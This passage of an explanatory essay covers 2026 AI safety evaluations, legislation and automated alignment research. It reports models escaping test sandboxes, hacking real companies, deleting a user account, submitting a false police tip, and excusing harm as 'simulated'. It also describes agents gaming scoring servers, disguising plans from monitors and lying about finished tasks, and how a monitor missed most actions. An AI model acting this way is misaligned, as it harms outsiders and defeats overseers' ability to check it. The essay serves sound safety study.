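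Suppose the second team finds 90 of 100 planted flaws. If its tools would also catch 90% of agents that became misaligned by accident, then q is 10%, and a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 1%. If accidental misalignment is much harder to find and the tools catch only 5% of it, the probability stays at about 9.5%. Tests on planted flaws can't show which of these is true, just as tests on monkeys couldn't show how TGN1412 would affect people. On one standard set of planted flaws, a method did well by searching for simple triggers because most of the triggers in the set were simple. Planting a wider variety of flaws makes this kind of mistake less likely.

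Testbeds are still valuable to someone who accepts Cohen's argument. They are safe and repeatable, and they could build up the evidence that would eventually justify relaxing the ban. But generalizing from planted flaws to real ones is a large step, and with an agent that might escape, a developer who generalized wrongly might not be able to correct the mistake.

### Evidence that an agent couldn't escape

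A developer can also argue that an agent would be unable to escape even if it tried. The ban allows for this argument, since it exempts agents below a certain level of capability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to establish one. METR relied instead on the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate cutting-edge research projects lasting several weeks. In September, before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR judged that this model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Escaping might take less ability than automating research, or different abilities.

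AISI tested something closer to escape by having models try to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so the result doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 could get past strong defences. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. An argument that a model is safe because of what it can't do therefore has to be checked again for each new model.

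A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. Abilities are probably harder to hide than intentions, because a model would have to keep failing at tasks even while its developers rewarded it for success. Inability is therefore a better defence than good behaviour in a test, for as long as the model remains unable.

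### Who has to prove what

Cohen and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer by barring anyone from building a capable long-term planning agent until somebody can show that it is safe. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, puts most of the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

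Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

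The difference in who bears the burden of proof matters most when tests are uninformative, because neither side can then prove its case, and the side that has to prove it loses. The agent that passed a test which misaligned agents pass 95% of the time still has about a 9.5% probability of being misaligned. Under the ban, the developer can't show that the agent is safe, so it stays unbuilt. Under the draft bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, while the developer could point to a passed test.

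There are decent reasons to make the government prove its case. Officials can misuse a power to block products, and Hashim attributes the draft partly to how the executive branch treated Anthropic. The 10% in the example is also only an assumption, and a developer might fairly object to losing years of work over a number that nobody can measure. But the government can reverse a mistaken block, while nobody could recall an agent that had escaped. For that harm, the developer should probably bear the burden of proof, at least if the class of agents is narrow enough that most companies never come close to building one.

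The quality of the tests would matter under either rule. The draft requires independent evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but it sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which would tend to be the ones that misaligned models pass easily. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill introduced in July, does set requirements for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's head of federal affairs committed to rewriting the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of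 the other complaints.

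## The 2026 security tests that reached real computer systems

Cohen fears that an agent might escape while its developers are testing it. A related but far less serious problem occurred in 2026, when several existing models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability.

Developers run such tests before releasing a model to find out how well it can break into computers, a skill that could help criminals, and which safeguards it needs. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment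 is properly contained.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests two days later. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April, and on 27 July it began notifying the three organisations affected. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

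An outside company called Irregular had built all four environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the repository removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that examine new software in isolation. But one system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

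Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise and then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. In four runs it attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. An unreleased research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

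In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

### Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), the company said its model had exploited a weakness in another firm's service. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* reports that Irregular was running that evaluation too, and Meta blamed its partner's mistake for the model's internet access.

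In May, Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers during another of Irregular's exercises, apparently because someone had configured it wrongly (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them.

AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, as it usually did in security tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI reported this on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

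Nine runs in 43 is about one in five. Anthropic's first review had found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The exercises and models differed, so the two rates can't be compared fairly, but they show that a low rate in one set of tests may be a poor predictor of the rate in the next.

### A false tip to the police

Tests other than hacking exercises have also affected outsiders. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

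Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

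Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

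### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and for pursuing the task recklessly.

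The case against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It reliably abandoned the plan only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet.

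Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed the organisers had arranged permission. It acted against the company's site in about 69% of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped on its own. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The original run was probably lucky, so it is weak evidence for the suggestion that newer models behave better.

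### What a simulation can and can't show

Isolation protects outsiders but makes a test less like real use. The developer has to replace the internet with imitation websites, companies and people, and any flaw in them may reveal to the model that it is being tested. An isolated test also can't show directly what a model would do if it found a real connection. Anthropic's audits before release hadn't revealed that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The accident provided that evidence but harmed outsiders. This is a problem for the gate because the unsafe test was more informative.

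In these incidents, the idea that nothing was real served as an excuse for doing harm, although a model that recognises a test may instead behave better to pass it. In one set of replays, Anthropic inserted a sentence into the research model's reasoning. The model always stopped when the sentence described the situation as real and never stopped when it described the internet as simulated.

This makes bad behaviour in a simulation hard to interpret. A pilot who tries a reckless landing in a flight simulator may be perfectly careful with passengers aboard, provided that the pilot can tell the difference. Let m be the chance that a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, a the chance that it does harm when it makes that mistake, and b the chance that it does harm when it knows the system is real. Its chance of doing harm in a real situation is then

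m × a + (1 − m) × b

Suppose a model does harm 80% of the time when it believes it is in a simulation, and never when it believes the situation is real. If it mistakes real situations for simulations 1% of the time, it does harm in 0.8% of real situations, but if it makes that mistake half the time, it does harm in 40% of them. A simulated test can help estimate how often the model does harm when it believes it is in a simulation. It can't directly measure how often the model mistakes a real situation for a simulation, because during the test that belief is correct.

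Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They are probably an improvement on Mythos 5, but nobody can convert the 33% into a rate for the real internet. Even the formula assumes that a model's beliefs determine its actions, and the replays of Mythos 5 give some reason to doubt that.

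### A check before the test

A test of an agent that can affect the outside world is itself a deployment, so it has to pass the gate too. In this case, the task is to attempt a specific exercise on specific machines, and the harm is damage to outsiders. People have to collect the evidence safely before the agent starts.

An engineer can look for an open connection with an ordinary program that can't attack anything, so the tests don't require an endless series of earlier tests. Doing this carefully would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. It wouldn't have revealed an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models exploited, so somebody also has to find out whether a capable agent can break through a closed boundary.

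Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out a sensible order for these checks. Evaluators first have the model examine the configuration for weaknesses, then let it try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They also confirm that the exercise can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look outside the exercise for a solution. During the run, a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model leaves the permitted area.

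Anthropic also asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the statement becomes false and may lead the model to doubt genuine evidence. The instruction still applies, though the model may not follow it for long. In replays, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time if it came just before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

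Reading transcripts afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of them. If it had checked a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 53% chance of missing all six harmful ones. One of its newer monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident even when given the transcript. That monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation, which made the actions look permissible. It flagged about 50% once Anthropic removed the reasoning. A later review also can't undo a break-in, so a monitor meant to make the test safe has to block the action before it happens.

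### Were these ordinary mistakes?

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI escape was mainly a failure of containment, that long-established security practices still determine the outcome, and that the same lessons apply to Anthropic's incidents. Several facts support this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The same supplier was involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so correcting one company's procedures might have prevented most of the cases. Some fixes also take very little effort. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with clear permission to quit a broken exercise, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

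But not all of these incidents came from configuration errors. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment. AISI had chosen to provide internet access, as had whoever set up the test that led to the Philadelphia tip.

The trouble with Mythos 5 also came partly from its training. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the practice a mistake. A better firewall would have protected outsiders, but it would not have made the model less reckless.

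Checking a test beforehand would largely consist of making these same easy fixes, so their ease is also a poor argument against checking. Confirming that a network is closed takes far less work than searching 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic later did to see whether it had missed anything else.

Giving up live access has greater drawbacks. Many people use AI agents on the real web, and a developer that tests only on imitation websites learns less about how its agents will behave there. Stopping the tests altogether could be worse, since the developer would release models without knowing what they can do. As a compromise for ordinary browsing, the developer could let the model read live pages but have a person approve anything it sends. A reviewer could easily have stopped the false tip, but a test with thousands of runs would need many reviewers to read every form.

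## Alignment research with a measurable score

Nobody can read every step of thousands of AI runs, but people have much less to read if a computer can score each result. Two 2026 studies from Anthropic's Fellows Program relied on such scores to automate some alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. The researchers chose problems where they could measure success, let AI agents try many solutions, and kept those that scored best.

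### A weak teacher and a strong student

People train today's models partly by rating their answers, which won't work well once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem with two existing models. A weak model takes the place of the human raters and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. Researchers then train a stronger model on those labels and hope it will use what it has already learned about the task instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

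They measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. If it only matched its teacher, its PGR would be 0. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also trained it to be more confident in its own answers.

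*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The strong model had to learn to tell which of two chatbot answers was better. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The researchers started each agent in a different, deliberately vague direction, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

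Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and a cost of about $18,000. With the invented figures above, the student's accuracy would be 64.6% at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% at the agents'.

Many of the agents' ideas were easy to understand. In one, the student trains first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then more gently on all of them. This method had a PGR of 0.68, about three times the researchers' best score.

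The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. They also used only published methods, while the agents could try anything. But the agents cost $22 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra hours.

The agents had developed their methods on chatbot answers, so the researchers tested two of the best on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that the top method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code score was still double that of the best human-tuned method. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

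Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's commercial models. The method had nearly closed the gap between two small models, but here the improvement was only half a point, which could easily have been chance. The method relied on the untrained model's own preferences between two answers, and these were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. The researchers tried only one method and a simple way of asking for the preferences, so another attempt might succeed.

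### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues tried to make their tests hard to cheat on, but the agents found several ways to cheat that the team hadn't predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and recorded which ones worked. This gave good labels, but the experiment was meant to represent work that nobody can run or look up, where this approach wouldn't help.

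Other agents exploited the scoring server. For each of the five test questions they were least sure about, they changed their answer, resubmitted everything else unchanged, and checked whether the PGR rose. If it did, the new answer was right. They also trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the model that scored highest by chance.

Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could score their work as often as they liked, so even an honest agent was choosing ideas by their test scores, and the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence because the agents hadn't developed the two methods on those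 tasks, although the researchers allowed some adjustment of the settings.

### Ten measured failures

The August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the score much harder to game. It used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small, openly available models. These included deception, which here means saying something under pressure that the model otherwise treats as false, and sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and a separate program then tested the trained model.

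The program used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these shares using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks. The ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is

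(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 33%

If the method made no progress on the third benchmark, its total would be zero however well it did on the others, so an agent couldn't win by improving only the easiest one. Chen and colleagues report that the best totals ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception.

For each failure, the researchers also hid one test in an account the agents had no permission to read. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing, the agents worked with text benchmarks, while the hidden test gave the model control of software tools. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures.

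The researchers then used the hidden tests to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so they needed another independent check. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations for another and a judge model scores the second model's behaviour. The chosen methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

The Petri results also suggest limits to how far the benchmark scores can be trusted. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7, so the winning method apparently made the model no more honest than the middle-ranked one did. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of two failures, and they treat this as a question for further work.

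To check that a fix didn't ruin the model for other uses, the researchers tested each trained model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow instructions, with 200 or 300 questions on each. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its new score lay entirely below the interval for the old one. With so few questions, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to lead to rejection. All ten winning fixes made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but all ten passed. The check would catch a collapse, but it can miss a model failing to follow one more instruction in ten, which many users would notice.

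### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had up to eight hours per idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers don't call this a direct comparison, mainly because the humans never saw how their ideas performed. An agent whose first attempt damaged the model's ability to follow instructions could see the result and try something gentler, while a human idea that did the same damage scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

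The agents also had more chances of a lucky score. Their figure was the best of about 150 scored methods, while the humans submitted between one and seven ideas per failure. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved each score by 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high.

Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results either. Human ideas may still have helped, because all the agents began by reading a survey of published research. But the result suggests that people's time may be better spent on something other than proposing methods, such as deciding what the score should measure.

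### Cheating and narrow benchmarks

One AI monitor checked each method's code before training, and another read the agents' work afterwards, including their reasoning. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

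That is reassuring about the published results, but the true rate could be higher than 2.4%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could cherry-pick its runs more carefully or tamper with the scoring.

Honest agents also produced misleading results when they had only one benchmark to improve on. One team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its only benchmark. On two unseen benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that a model will comply. Each team improved scores on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

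A model could do well on the jailbreak benchmarks by refusing every request, so the researchers also tested harmless requests. On one benchmark, the methods that failed this check had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. At worst, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, some of the least useful models would have ranked at the top.

### Why this work might be safe to automate

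Chen and colleagues describe their task as comparatively safe to automate because, as they first put it, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". They contrast it with the hard-to-supervise work that worries Bowkis and colleagues, where people's flawed judgement can let an agent's mistakes through.

This is largely right about the search for fixes. If an agent proposes a useless method, the method gets a low score and the researchers discard the model. The models were small, and nobody was relying on them. The task being gated is developing training methods for these models, and the researchers can safely collect all the evidence they need about each attempt. The 2026 security tests showed that they still have to confine the agents, which could search the web.

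Using a fix is a separate task from developing it. A method that raises the score without making a model more honest does little harm in the laboratory. It could do great harm if a company believed the score and removed another safeguard, or released a model it would otherwise have held back. The fix would have passed the benchmark, but people would have decided to trust that result.

The word "objective" was also too strong, because language models graded some of the answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) revises the sentence to contrast "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" with open-ended human judgement. The new title is also narrower and fits the evidence better.

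### Choosing what to measure

People made many judgements before the agents in the August study started work. They chose the ten failures and selected the benchmarks, reading about 25 questions and 25 answers from each. They decided how many benchmarks to combine and how much loss of ability to tolerate, and they thought of testing harmless requests. The single-benchmark experiments show how much these choices matter. Chen and colleagues admit that it is hard to know in advance which benchmark will lead to fixes that work elsewhere.

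Human researchers who relied on the same benchmarks would face the same problem, but agents try many more methods, which gives them more chances to find one that fits a benchmark's flaws. Testing 150 automated ideas may therefore require a better benchmark than testing a few human ones.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. AI can suggest ways to make a concern precise, but in Africa's view it can't yet replace people in judging whether a suggestion captures the right concern. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that people still play a pivotal role when agents help create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. It also finds that current agents aren't good enough at locating reward hacks, so a developer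 can't rely on another agent to judge whether a benchmark is sound.

A score can sometimes hinder research. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes a run in which agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. Their first attempts already got the top score, so they invented harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run. In another run, agents were supposed to collect evidence for a blog post, which an AI judge scored. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it in the hope of a higher score. These are only a few runs, but they suggest that agents may do better research when they can't just try to raise a score.

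### From small models to stronger ones

Someone also has to judge whether a fix that works on one model will work on a more powerful one. The August study's methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, which is encouraging, but the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

In a smaller experiment that came closer to the situation that matters, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. They also didn't test whether the fixes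 would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Weak-to-strong supervision has a more basic limit. Calculating the PGR requires a ceiling, and measuring the ceiling requires correct labels. Nobody would have those labels for work that no human can judge, so nobody could calculate the PGR in the case the research is meant to prepare for. People would have to infer from easier cases whether the method still worked.

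Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this inference might fail. First, a future model will probably have learned a great deal about how people think, which could make it better at copying its human teachers' mistakes than today's strong models are at copying a small model's. Second, today's strong models were trained on human-written text about the tasks in these experiments, which may make the relevant abilities fairly easy to draw out. Abilities that go beyond anything in human writing could be harder.

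Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train models to judge fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which research projects are worth doing. If they do, the April study would be much more valuable than one would guess from its score. The failure to transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution, especially since the researchers could measure that failure and might not be able to measure one on a fuzzy task.

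Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep making these inferences during the early stages of automation, while agents run more of the experiments. They warn of further errors when people combine many such results to judge a whole model. Some dangers will have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers would be unlikely to find them with half an hour of training and a quick test.

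## Judging whether the next model is safe

Before a company releases a new model, someone has to combine the results of many studies and judge how likely the model as a whole is to be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent isn't scheming. A scheming agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. To justify a release, the estimate must be calibrated and show that the risk is low.

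This task fails the gate more clearly than any other in AI development. The direct way to check a safety assessment is to release the model where it could do serious harm and see what it does. If the assessment was wrong and the model is capable enough, the company may find out too late to correct the mistake. Testing the model's honesty and examining its internal workings are safer, but these are proxies, and somebody has to judge how much they reveal about the model in real use.

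### How the plan could fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan that resembles several published proposals. A company builds a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of the current agent work with human researchers to align the next one, and together they assess it. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. People hand more of the research to the agents each time. The hope is that each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can do the work needed to align it.

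The plan requires a first agent that isn't scheming, since a schemer could sabotage the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though the researchers would then at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both problems aside. They argue that even if no agent is scheming, the company could release a dangerous model while everyone involved was confident it was safe.

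In the early stages, people would still make most of the difficult judgements, but agents would make some of them in work that looks clear-cut. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation in which they might appear, interpret what the model did and decide how to present the results. Later, agents would invent the metrics and write much of the assessment, and people would act more like a funding body that reads reports from the researchers it supports.

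Many of these judgements are hard to supervise, so agents trained on people's approval would learn people's mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues note that experiments correct such mistakes well in physics but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. With a very capable model, a mistake may come to light only when the model is released. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents would have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and that researchers have made little progress on training them to do so.

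Small risks also add up over a series of agents. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of approving a scheming agent. Over ten generations, the chance of approving at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

if the errors are independent. The real figure could be worse, because a scheming agent that got through would help to assess the next one. Each assessment therefore has to answer a further question, which is whether people will be able to check the new agent's research well enough to rely on it.

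### Why reviewers might miss an AI's mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find than a human researcher's. One is that training rewards agents for work that looks right to people. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. Further training then eliminates 72 of those 80 but none of the 20 that reviewers missed. The agent now makes only 28 errors, but reviewers catch 8 of them, or 29%, down from 80%. Because reviewers see a tenth as many errors as before, they might think the work is ten times better, when it is less than four times better.

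Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily correct this but might never think to look. Models can also sometimes recognise an author from subtle clues, so the model being tested might identify a test from the way another AI wrote it.

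Agents can produce papers faster than people can read them carefully, and a larger collection of papers can contain more hidden connections. Copies of one agent also share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The solution for a superintelligent system might depend on arguments that no human can follow, in which case reviewers could not find an error in it.

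Most of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but the developers were able to detect the cheating. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

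Researchers could test part of the forecast safely. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished too recently to be in their training data, and checking whether the agents reach the right results. Both experiments would show how often reviewers miss mistakes on work with known answers, but not whether the same rate applies to work that nobody can mark.

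### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if each study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company starts out thinking that its new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and runs ten studies. A model that isn't scheming passes all of them, while a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that passed them all is scheming is

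(1/1,024) / (1/1,024 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption, and that if they do, a scheming model passes every one. Its chance of passing all ten becomes 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, and the result is

0.101 / (0.101 + 1) ≈ 9%

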